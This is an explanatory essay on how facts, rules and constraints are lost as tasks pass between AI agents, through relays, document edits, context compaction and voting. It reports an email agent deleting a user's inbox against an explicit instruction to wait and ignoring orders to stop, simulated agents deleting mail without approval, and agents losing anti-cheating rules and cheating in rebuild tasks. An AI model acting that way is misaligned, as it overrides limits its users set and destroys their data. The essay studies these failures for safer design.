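Zeng ran a relay that comes close to pure copying: six agents in turn restated a brief of twelve facts. A strong model answered twelve questions from each agent's message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. The facts were invented, so the model could not answer from general knowledge.

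The briefs travelled in five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word
- JSON, a structured data format, with six fixed headings such as "people" and "prohibitions"
- triples, which are lines consisting of a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, each with a label and a value

When DeepSeek-v4-flash relayed the text, at least 97.3 per cent of the facts survived six hops in every format. Key-value lines had the lowest survival rate, and nearly all of their loss happened at the first hop, when the agent converted prose into that format. Free prose lost facts gradually, with survival falling 0.4 percentage points between the first hop and the sixth.

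A survival rate of 97.3 per cent is less reassuring if every item has to be right. If the losses were independent, about 72 per cent of twelve-fact briefs would be complete, but only 6 per cent of briefs with 100 facts. Since the loss occurs only once, the number of hops hardly matters. At this rate a brief has an even chance of arriving complete if it has about 25 items, whether it travels two hops or twenty. (The calculation is too pessimistic if the format always loses the same awkward kind of fact.)

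Prose with the precision instruction did best. All 1,200 facts in 100 briefs were still right after six hops, so single facts were copied 7,200 times without an error. Such a run would have less than a one in twenty chance if the true error rate were above 0.04 per cent per fact per hop. If the rate is no higher than that, the previous section's formula gives a 100-item brief at least an even chance of lasting 16 hops. For free prose, the error rate after the first hop is about 0.08 per cent, which gives an even chance of lasting about 9 hops.

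These extrapolations are shaky because Zeng never varied the length of the briefs. Each had twelve facts, and a typical message was only about 140 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of one), so the experiment can't show whether the error rate would stay the same for 100 items. The perfect score also seems to depend somewhat on the model. In a partial repeat with another strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, the share of facts that survived in their exact wording fell from 99.9 per cent after one hop to 99.5 per cent after six.

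Real agents usually have other work besides relaying, so Zeng ran a version in which each agent first had to explain which element of the handoff was most urgent. The messages became 24 to 53 per cent longer, but the share of surviving facts changed by less than two percentage points in every format.

### A weak model in the same relay

Zeng repeated the relay with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. After six hops, 61 to 82 per cent of the facts remained, depending on the format. The table separates the first hop from the later ones, and its last column gives the average rate of loss that would produce the decline between them.

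| Format | Facts right after hop 1 | Facts right after hop 6 | Loss per fact and hop after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 96% | 82% | 3.2% |
| JSON | 80% | 75% | 1.2% |
| Triples | 82% | 61% | 5.7% |
| Key-value lines | 77% | 62% | 4.0% |

Free prose lost about as many facts as triples did after the first hop.

The small model did poorly at turning prose into JSON, but it lost few facts once they were in JSON. Zeng suggests that the fixed headings give each fact a stable place in the message. The model may also have seen a lot of JSON in training, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the losses continued at the same pace, JSON would overtake the precision instruction after nine or ten hops. Zeng also predicts that a strong model could write the JSON once and weak models could then relay it cheaply, but did not test this.

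A format check would have caught almost none of these losses. About 99 per cent of the small model's JSON messages were correctly formatted, but by the end a quarter of their facts were wrong or missing.

With the precision instruction, the small model's error rate is 3.2 per cent, which limits the number of items multiplied by the number of hops to about 21. Even a twelve-fact brief would probably contain an error after two hops. The strong model's limit under the same instruction is at least 80 times as high, so the choice of model matters far more here than any plausible shortening of the brief.

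### A planted error

Zeng also tested whether the formats help agents correct a mistake. After the third hop of the small model's relay, a program replaced the owner's name with another plausible name. The chain then continued for three more hops in two versions, one with the wrong name and one with the right name.

The wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100 per cent of the chains, depending on the format. In the undamaged versions, the right name survived in 86 to 100 per cent. The model copied both about equally well, as one would expect when nothing favours the correct version.

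No other fact in the brief implied the right name, so by the data processing inequality no agent could have recovered it from the message. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would repair an error that contradicts something else in the brief.

The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. For JSON and triples, the data rule out an average loss of more than about 3 percentage points among those facts, but for free prose the loss could be as high as 13 points. An error in a fact that others depend on, like the starting date in the previous section, might well do more harm.

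### Why accuracy collapsed in another relay

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports a much bleaker result, often cited in discussions of agent chains. Accuracy fell from 90.7 per cent to 22.5 per cent over five stages when GPT-4.1 mini was given 200 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

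| Number of agents | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Accuracy fell by more than half at the first handoff, and adding a third agent made no further difference. Gradual copying errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but the agents' instructions explain it. In the three-agent version, the first agent was told to analyse what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, but not to answer it. The second saw only this analysis and had to reason about the options. The third saw only the second's reasoning and picked a letter.

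The first agent had no instruction to repeat the question or the four options. If its analysis left them out, the later agents had to choose between letters whose meaning they didn't know. A single agent could answer nine in ten questions, so the first agent could usually have worked out the answer, but it was instructed not to pass it on. The experiment therefore measures how badly a chain performs when its first message omits what the last agent needs, and provides little evidence about copying accuracy.

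This reading is supported by a variation in which Ao and colleagues had the first agent pass on its estimated probabilities for the four options instead of prose. On the 50 questions tested, three-agent chains answered 75.2 per cent correctly with probabilities and 58.1 per cent with prose. The four numbers are much shorter than two or three paragraphs, but they contain what the last agent needs.

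The paper's theory makes the same point. Let Y be the correct answer, M₀ what the first agent knows, and M₁ to M_n the successive messages. If the last agent makes the best possible use of its message and logarithmic loss measures the quality of its forecast, the chain costs

I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_(n−1) | M_n).

Each term is the information about the answer lost between one message and the next. No term can be negative, so extra stages never help unless they bring in new information. But a stage that preserves everything relevant adds zero, which is nearly what happened in most of Zeng's strong relay, so the number of stages is a poor guide to how much a chain loses.

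### Twenty edits to a document

Most delegated work lies between these two experiments. Agents are supposed to change part of a document and leave the rest intact. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They ran 19 models on their DELEGATE-52 test, which uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

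The method uses edits that can be undone, so the result can be checked against the original document instead of a reference answer. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and a new session of the same model then merges the files back into one ledger, sorted by date. A perfect model would reproduce the original. The experiment chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits. Each session received only the current documents and an instruction, so the document in effect passed through 20 agents in turn.

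Ordinary text comparison would penalise harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kilograms for 200 grams. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a program for each field that extracts the content and scores its similarity to the original. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40 per cent of the score, the steps for 40 and the tips for 20. Because of this weighting, a score of 75 per cent doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the items are wrong.

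After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 per cent, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1 and GPT 5.4 71.5, an average loss of about 25 per cent for the three best models. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50 per cent. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. Gemini reached 98 per cent, the level Laban and colleagues consider ready for delegation, in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured documents than with ordinary prose.

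With basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the four models tested did about 6 percentage points worse on average than without them. They often rewrote files by hand instead of running code, which can leave untouched lines exactly as they were. GPT 5.4 ran code for 45 per cent of its edits and GPT 4.1 for only 10 per cent, so newer agents may avoid more of the copying. Laban and colleagues note that their set-up was far from the best available.

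The scores cover models released up to March 2026. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 per cent, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5 per cent. If that pace continues, all three leading models will probably look dated soon.

### Longer documents lose a larger share

In one part of the study, Laban and colleagues varied document length. They started with five documents from different fields, including an accounting ledger, a calendar and a playlist, each about 10,000 tokens long. They removed entries to make shorter versions, down to about 1,000 tokens, and had GPT 5.4 apply the same edits to every version.

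| Document length (tokens) | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Edits at which the score was first below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3% | 91.4% | not within 20 |
| 2,000 | 98.4% | 89.9% | 20 |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 79.0% | 8 |
| 6,000 | 98.7% | 72.3% | 8 |
| 8,000 | 94.1% | 67.4% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 90.1% | 59.9% | 4 |

The loss after 20 edits rose from about 9 per cent to 40 per cent as documents got longer, so the error rate per entry seems to increase with length. If every entry had the same chance of damage per edit, a long document would contain more errors than a short one, but the same share of its content would stay intact.

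Between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, the error rate is roughly proportional to length. The negative natural logarithm of the final score gives the accumulated loss rate, which is 0.11 at 2,000 tokens, 0.24 at 4,000 and 0.51 at 10,000, or 0.05 to 0.06 per thousand tokens. By the previous section's calculation for this case, a specification twice as long would last only a quarter as many hops if every item had to be right.

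The pattern is similar under the more lenient standard in the table's last column. In every row for texts of 2,000 tokens or more, length multiplied by the number of edits is between 32,000 and 48,000.

These numbers are tentative because they come from one model and each row covers only five documents. After two edits, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token ones. Sorting or splitting a list also gets harder as the list grows, which may not be true of restating it. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that the error rate depends on length, and it points towards a stricter limit than the simple formula gives.

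After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved about 90 per cent of a 2,000-token document and 60 per cent of a 10,000-token one. Splitting a 10,000-token specification into five short documents would therefore probably preserve more of it, but only if the edits don't need the whole specification at once.

Laban and colleagues found that each extra thousand tokens increased the loss by 0.7 percentage points after two edits, or one round trip, and by 3.6 points after 20 edits. They conclude from this that the harm from length snowballs, but it grew only about fivefold over ten round trips. A constant extra loss at every round trip would have made it grow about tenfold.

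### Why the loss slows down

The loss also slows in the main experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 per cent after the first round trip. If every round trip preserved that share, the score after ten would be 0.968^10, or 72 per cent, but Gemini scored 80.9. For GPT 5.4, the same calculation gives 56 per cent, but it scored 71.5. In a longer run with some of the models, GPT 5.4 still scored 58.7 per cent after 100 edits.

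Part of the reason is that the tasks repeat. Each document came with only five to ten different edits, so later round trips often reused one. GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 per cent after repeating a single edit and its reversal ten times, compared with 66.9 per cent when the edits rotated. This resembles the repeated translations that settled on a stable wording. Losses would probably slow down less in a chain where every agent does something new.

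Averaging over different documents has a similar effect. Suppose three quarters of the documents lose nothing and the rest lose 12.8 per cent of their remaining content on every round trip. The average score would be 96.8 per cent after one round trip and 81 per cent after ten. These figures are very close to Gemini's, even though each document's rate of loss stays constant.

The data on individual chains fit this explanation fairly well. Single round trips that lost at least ten percentage points accounted for 81 per cent of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86 per cent of Gemini's, and 62 per cent of Gemini's chains had no such failure. For a specification, this clustering means that more chains stay intact than the average score suggests, but a check of a few early handoffs could easily miss the one that ruins the document.

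The kind of damage also changes as models improve. Missing content accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the loss for the weakest models, but only 22 to 27 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, whose losses came mostly from content that was present but wrong. Counting the items in a brief is therefore probably a less useful check for better models.

### Briefs that go off target

He estimated how often delegation fails in a working system, which experiments with invented facts or reversible edits can't show. He used 1,012 records of multi-agent runs on standard tests, which other researchers had labelled for coordination failures, such as an agent drifting from its task or ignoring what another agent told it.

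The labels apply to whole runs, so He had to infer the rate per brief. In his model, a run with h handoffs shows a failure with probability

1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)^h,

where q is the chance that one brief goes off target and α is a baseline for each software framework, covering failures that don't depend on the number of handoffs. The estimate of q is 6.1 per cent, or about one brief in sixteen. At that rate, half of all runs with 11 briefs would include at least one that went wrong.

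The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Almost all runs in the framework MetaGPT had four handoffs, and 63 per cent of the runs showed a failure. Without a baseline, this would imply that 22 per cent of briefs go off target at each handoff, but a general weakness of the framework would explain the failures equally well. Only a framework in which the number of handoffs varies can distinguish between these explanations, and the estimate depends mostly on one such framework, Magentic.

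He regards the figure as an upper bound, partly because a run that is already failing tends to repeat itself, which produces more handoffs. Counting only derailed tasks and ignored input as failures gives 2.3 per cent. Neither figure is a copying error rate, because an agent can ignore a brief that was copied accurately.

*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of agents with different roles in a company, gives examples of failures. Some agents never delegated a task that only another agent could do, and others left out information that the receiving agent needed. One agent requested quality checks on a code branch before creating it, so the checks failed, and they would have failed even if the request had been copied accurately.

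### Receiving an instruction and obeying it

A brief may arrive complete and still contain more than the last agent can follow at once. On the curve Vasileva fitted to her tests, the average model meets each of twelve simultaneous writing conditions only about 29 per cent of the time. Even GPT-5.5, the best model, often missed at least one condition. Zeng's strong relay, by contrast, passed on twelve facts almost without loss.

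The two tasks differ too much to compare directly, but for short briefs and capable models, obeying all the instructions is probably harder than copying them. This matters more for items that apply throughout the work. The agent that migrates the billing software needs a port number only when it configures that port, and can look it up then, but it has to respect all 15 prohibitions at every step.

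## What is lost when each handoff is a summary

Zeng's strong relay kept nearly every fact because each message had room for all twelve. A summary is shorter than its source, so an agent writing one must leave things out, however accurately it copies the rest.

Compaction makes such summaries routine, because an agent needs one whenever its context window fills up. The full record often stays on disk, but the agent no longer works from it, and the next compaction condenses the previous summary along with whatever has happened since. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain that condensing a record of 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs about $13 and takes about 26 minutes, so an agent can't condense the full record again for every question. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

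### How much a summary can hold

In the theory of Tirmazi and colleagues, a condenser turns a set of items into a message of at most B bits before anyone asks a question, and an interpreter later answers the question from that message alone. Computer scientists already knew this problem as one-way communication, in which Alice knows the items, Bob knows only the question, and the number of bits she must send him is the one-way communication complexity. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest possible summary has exactly this size, because any rule Alice could write by is a condenser and any rule Bob could answer by is an interpreter. Known lower bounds therefore apply to every summary, whichever model writes or reads it.

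The paper's main example is an agent that notes which software packages a program uses. Later, someone supplies a list of unsafe packages and asks whether the program uses any of them. Because that list could consist of any single package, the summary must record exactly which packages the program uses. For N packages out of U possible ones, this takes at least N log₂(U/N) bits. With 100 packages out of about a million, that is roughly 1,340 bits. Listing them takes 2,000 bits, so a summary can save at most a third.

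A similar count limits how long a specification can be. Suppose a brief has L items, each with two equally likely values, and is summarized in B bits. There are 2^L possible briefs but only 2^B possible summaries, so if L is greater than B, the chance of recovering every item is at most 2^(B − L). A 100-bit summary can always preserve a brief of 100 items, but it preserves one of 101 items at most half the time, and one of 110 items less than once in a thousand times. This limit is sharper than Eigen's. It comes from the size of the summary rather than from copying errors, so it applies at the first handoff and more accurate copying doesn't raise it. Items the reader could have guessed need fewer bits, so the limit mainly affects unusual ones.

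Real summaries are short enough for this to matter. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that summaries hardly got longer when the record grew from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, they averaged about 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model and the material. Zeng's messages used about 12 tokens per fact, and at that rate the 100-item billing brief alone would need about 1,200. This limit is less strict than the theoretical one, since the prompt could be changed to request longer summaries.

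Summaries can also hold much less information than their length allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that, after compaction, it would only have to say whether a given address was on the list. The summaries described the kinds of address, and answers based on them were wrong 50.5 to 55.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The model was wrong only 2 per cent of the time when it could see the whole list. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time with the same number of bits as the summaries. A list of web addresses suits a prose summary unusually badly, so the gap may be smaller for a brief.

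### Rules that disappear from long records

Wang and colleagues studied side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task that stay in force until the user changes them. One example is an instruction to show the user every email draft before sending it. They inserted 15 constraints into records of about 100,000 tokens or more, had various compactors summarise the records, and used another model to judge whether each summary still contained the constraint. On average, 17 per cent of the constraints survived.

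GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 per cent of the constraints in its best setting and 6.7 per cent in its worst. Summaries of longer records kept a much smaller share, as one would expect when summaries stay the same size. In one set of agent records, the best open-weight compactor kept about 90 per cent of the constraints from 10,000 tokens but only 36 per cent from 100,000. That compactor also kept 36 per cent of constraints from the start of the record, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the end, which is a problem for specifications because they usually come first. Marking a constraint as important or repeating it helped somewhat.

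The 17 per cent average is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work. In two of the three sets, Wang and colleagues built long records by joining separate conversations, so a rule from the first conversation could easily look irrelevant by the end. But they also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, using the records of agents that had worked on those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent of these constraints.

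The results were much better when constraints no longer had to compete for space in the summary. A small model read each user message and added any lasting constraint to a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. This preserved over 90 per cent of the constraints.

### An inbox cleared without permission

One of their tests recreates an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to manage her email. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway and kept going despite her orders to stop. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes Yue's post about running to the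 computer "like I was defusing a bomb" because she couldn't stop the agent from her phone.

Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). It still had what it needed for a clean-up, since screenshots quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* show it planning to trash all mail older than 15 February that wasn't on its "keep list". Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, which she called a "rookie mistake". That inbox presumably never filled the context window, in which case no amount of testing on it would have revealed the problem.

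Wang and colleagues gave an agent running on the model gpt-oss-120b a similar instruction to wait and an inbox of 460 emails, which was large enough to force one compaction. The simulated user told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted mail after compaction in 30 of them.

The agent deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary still contained the rule (8 per cent), and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37 per cent). These percentages are rough, because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. When the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. Losing the rule therefore explains only part of the damage. Some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to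 making them, which a reminder may not fully undo.

### Limits on conduct go first

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 coding sessions between real users and agents. They extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and checked which ones appeared in the next summary. Overall, 81 per cent did, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. But the losses were very uneven:

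- 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, which state what to build
- 35.9 per cent of process instructions, which state how to work
- 36.8 per cent of scope exclusions, which state what to leave alone

Some of the seven categories of constraints were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a sixfold difference is unlikely to be chance. Suppose the billing brief's 40 settings are lost as often as feature requirements, its 15 prohibitions are lost as often as exclusions, and losses are independent. Then all 40 settings survive one compaction about 8 per cent of the time, and all 15 prohibitions survive about 0.1 per cent of the time.

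Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the constraints, though not correctly. In their experiments, the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, and the models still left many out. Another likely reason is that a prohibition leaves no trace while the agent obeys it. A required feature keeps reappearing in files, test results and messages, but if nobody rolls back the schema, nothing in the record mentions rollback again. Wang and colleagues' finding that repetition helps a constraint survive fits this explanation.

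Summarising is a kind of selection, but like the selection on Spiegelman's RNA, it favours usefulness for the next step over faithfulness to the original.

Ordinary performance tests may not reveal the loss. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access and no submission derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted regularly, test scores hardly changed with more frequent compaction. Agents could find the goal and their progress in their files, while the rules existed only in the conversation. (The lost rules can't explain why agents started to cheat in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.)

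Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The GPT models compacted often, so they probably produced most of the later summaries. Part of the apparent rise may therefore come from this change in the mix of models.

### Summaries of summaries

Zahn and Chana (2026) measured repeated loss more directly in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They put 20 unusual project rules into a long conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, and compacted it three times. On average, 91 per cent of the rules survived the first round, 62 per cent the second and 46 per cent the third. If losses were independent, all 20 rules would survive one round 15 per cent of the time and two rounds about once in 14,000 trials. The model continued confidently, using ordinary defaults in place of the rules it had lost,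 as the chain of Bayesian learners would predict.

The text also shrank with each round, to a thirty-first of its original length, so this experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of brevity. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated them by keeping the length fixed.

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, such as which buttons to press and in what order. An agent played "lives" in a world and scored from 0 to 5 marks, depending on how far it got. Each world's rules fit into 300 characters, and even the weakest model reached the goal almost every time when it was given the rules written out that briefly.

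In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the relay, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on its own life and the note it had received. All six models did worse in the relay. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four lives, and for the other two, about as well as it had after three or fewer.

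Two other chains show where the loss came from. In one, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the full record of all earlier lives. In the other, each new agent received the full record and no note. For each model, the table gives the loss in marks on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| Model | Writing each note from the last | Compressing once | Changing the agent | Total |
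|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

Writing each note from the full record recovered 82 per cent of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40 per cent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Astra's figure looks especially high because its fresh agents did better than the agent that had lived through everything, which reduces the total loss. Repetition accounts for 60 per cent of the marks Astra lost to compression of either kind. Choosing the worlds with the largest losses may also exaggerate the effect, but across all 56 worlds Sol still regained 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost. For strong models, then, most of the loss comes from repeated summarising rather than from the 300-character limit.

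For Sol, a rule that one note stated correctly was also correct in the next 89 per cent of the time, while a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. At these rates, the share of correct rules would settle at about 56 per cent, and the actual share levelled off at about 50. Liu's explanation is that many rules only become apparent from several lives. An agent that has seen one life doesn't know which of its observations will matter later, so it leaves them out, and the next agent can't combine them with its own. Asking for a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open points didn't help, but allowing 1,500 characters did, apparently because longer notes had room for raw observations.

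The project lead on a billing migration states the rules at the start, so the agents don't have to discover them. The agents may still have to learn which rules matter, because the ban on schema rollback looks irrelevant until something breaks.

Liu recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This requires much less reading than going back to the record for every question, but it gets harder once the record is longer than the model's context window.

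### Where to show the original again

Re-grounding means showing the original text again to an agent far down the chain, so that it doesn't have to rely on a summary. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems that passed through three or four stages, each a separate call to the same model. In the strict version, every stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output, while in the re-grounded version it also saw the original problem. Bu, Peng and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two versions the decomposition tax.

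The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points, for Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model. It solved 15.0 per cent of one set of problems in the strict version and 55.5 per cent in the re-grounded one. In a single call, with no stages, it solved 79.5 per cent. The improvement from re-grounding came from the content of the problem rather than the longer prompt, because a version with nearly all the words blanked out recovered nothing in tests on another set of problems. Showing half of the words recovered almost nothing, and showing three quarters recovered only 15 to 40 per cent of the loss. A mathematics problem seems to resemble Eigen's single-peak landscape in that most of it is of little use without the rest.

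Much of the tax came from a single instruction, which told one stage to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" and so let it leave out how the quantities were related. Telling that stage to also keep "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma-3-12B's tax from 36.5 to 7.0 points in a three-stage version.

Bu and colleagues then asked which stage should see the problem again if only one can. In the most informative version, the first stage restated the problem in full, the second condensed it into a list, and the third worked from the list. For all seven models and both problem sets, showing the original to the third stage helped more than showing it to the second. Gemma-3-12B gained 23.5 points when only the third stage saw the original, almost as much as when every stage did, and lost 2.5 points when only the second stage saw it.

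The second stage already had a full restatement, so the original added little, and its instruction still made it leave out the relationships. The third stage had only the list, and by the data processing inequality it could not recover from the list what the list left out. It is less clear why re-grounding the second stage slightly hurt all seven models on one set of problems.

The size of the tax may differ on other tasks or with larger models. Bu and colleagues tested models of at most 24 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and the tax was smaller on the one other task they could measure cleanly. One of the newest models they tried, Gemma-4-12B, still lost 37.0 points.

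Liu's result is consistent with this. The full record helped the agent writing the summary, but that agent's input was already a summary from which earlier agents had left things out. In both experiments, the original helped an agent whose input had lost something, and in Bu and colleagues' experiment it didn't help an agent whose input was still complete. For the billing migration, this suggests giving the original brief to the agents that move the tables, which would otherwise see only a summary of it.

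## Checking, voting and testing in place of selection

An agent that can see the original brief can still write a faulty one for the next agent. A chain of agents has no built-in equivalent of the selection that removes faulty copies in Eigen's model, so engineers mostly use votes, tests and reviews. An experiment in which language models did undergo selection helps in judging how much these methods achieve.

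### Language models that reproduce

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, bred small language models that write the genomes of their offspring. Each genome is a short Python program that trains a new model to reproduce the program's own text from memory. The experiment's software runs the program and then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and whatever the model writes becomes its offspring's genome. The model picks each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it sometimes writes a wrong character, which is a mutation.

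Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a 1,791-character genome that produced 60 offspring over three generations, 43 of them exact copies. The other 17 could not reproduce, because almost any change breaks a program.

To leave room for improvement, Hintze then built a less accurate copier. Its training settings came from 48 comment lines, where a mutation could change how well the next model learned the text without breaking the program. Only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Each of 100 organisms had the same computing budget and used whatever remained after training to produce offspring, and 100 offspring drawn at random formed the next generation. The starting genome had enough budget for 24 offspring, of which 1.3 on average were exact copies, barely more than the one it needed to replace itself.

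The population nearly died out, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms able to reproduce in the first three generations. Then two mutations spread, one that gave the model a larger network and one that made it learn faster. After 16 generations, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies. The set-up did not reward accuracy directly, but accurate copiers left more working descendants. Eigen's model keeps the error rate fixed, whereas here the genome influenced it, so selection could also improve the copying.

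In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by speed alone. A mutant that had lost its settings and hardly trained its model was extremely fast, and it supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. Spiegelman's RNA also evolved under selection for speed, but it had to keep the sequence that the replicase recognises, because a molecule without it left no copies.

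### What selection kept and what drifted

Hintze next followed single lines of descent whose genomes carried extra text. In one line, this text was a controller, a string of 64 letters that steers an agent in a simple game. The agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. At every step the software scored the controllers of 20 offspring and continued with the highest-scoring offspring that could still reproduce. A random controller handles about 47 per cent of the blocks correctly, and the best possible controller without memory handles 77.5 per cent. The line passed that second level within 8 steps and had a perfect controller at step 107.

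The other lines carried text that had no use. One held 100 facts, written as questions and answers. After 300 steps, 26 of these entries had changed. "Sport played at Wimbledon", for example, had become "Sporo played at Wimbledon". That is a loss of about 0.1 per cent per entry per step. At that error rate, a 100-item brief has an even chance of lasting seven hops. The model still answered 84 of the 100 questions, so its knowledge was damaged less than the text.

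A third line carried a story, which shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters through two deletions and moved steadily away from its original meaning. Selection may have favoured the deletions, because it partly rewarded using fewer resources in this line, and a shorter genome takes fewer to copy.

In the line with the controller, only the game score counted, so even the copying machinery was unprotected and drifted. At step 2, a mutation doubled the work needed to make a copy. At step 97, another damaged the code that varied the controller, leaving that code unable to write three of the twelve letters it used. An instruction on how each agent should check its handoff would have the same weakness if agents passed it along the chain as ordinary text.

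These are single lines of descent, so the exact numbers could easily have been different. Eigen's theory would lead us to expect the contrast between the perfect controller and the decaying text.

### Populations that melted down or froze

In another version, offspring inherited the parent's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) without new training. The model now wrote a program that copied the weights and changed a few at random. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, with selection based on the block-catching game.

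At the highest mutation rate, a child differed from its parent in about one of 10,761 weights, yet most of these populations died out. About 70 per cent of the text was the program, so most mutations that changed the text damaged the ability to reproduce instead of varying the controller. Harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them, a process called mutational meltdown. At all four rates, the controllers improved only from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent on average.

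Twelve populations at the highest rate survived by switching mutation off. Each had independently acquired the characters "#0" in the line that changes the weights, which turned the rest of that line into a comment that Python ignores. Every child was then identical to its parent, and none was a lethal mutant, so the variant took over. When Hintze gave identical children a fitness of zero, all 80 further populations died out.

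A frozen population can no longer adapt, but that is no drawback for the billing brief. Software can freeze the brief from the start by copying it character by character.

### A vote on every step

When agents have to write something new, voting can filter out their mistakes. The best example is still Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi experiment, in which agents voted on every move and an option needed a three-vote lead to win. In their model, the cost of a task with s steps grows as s ln s, so a task ten times as long costs about twelve times as much. Nearly all of that cost comes from the first three votes on each move, because the number of undecided moves then falls exponentially.

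A vote favours the most common answer and needs no specification to compare answers with, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. The software must also recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle. Two agents that restate the billing brief will almost never choose the same words, so the vote would have to be taken item by item. Port numbers are easy to compare, but deciding whether "no schema rollback" and "avoid rolling back the schema" are the same rule takes another model, which can be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model this way but required exact matches in their own run.

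Computer programs present the same difficulty, because many different programs can be correct. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five attempts raised the success rate by only 2.0 percentage points on a set of programming problems and by 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

Voting can also make things worse when most attempts fail. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reports that at least half of 30 agents failed on 23 of 55 real programming tasks. If each agent cast one vote for either a right or a wrong answer, the result would be wrong or tied on all 23.

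Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found the clearest limit to step-by-step voting using Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With a required margin of three votes, the model o4-mini solved 76 per cent of 143-move puzzles but only 16 per cent of 168-move puzzles. If all moves were equally hard, the extra 25 moves would have lowered the success rate to about 72 per cent. The much larger drop came from a few moves that the model got wrong more than half the time, where adding votes made the wrong move more likely to win.

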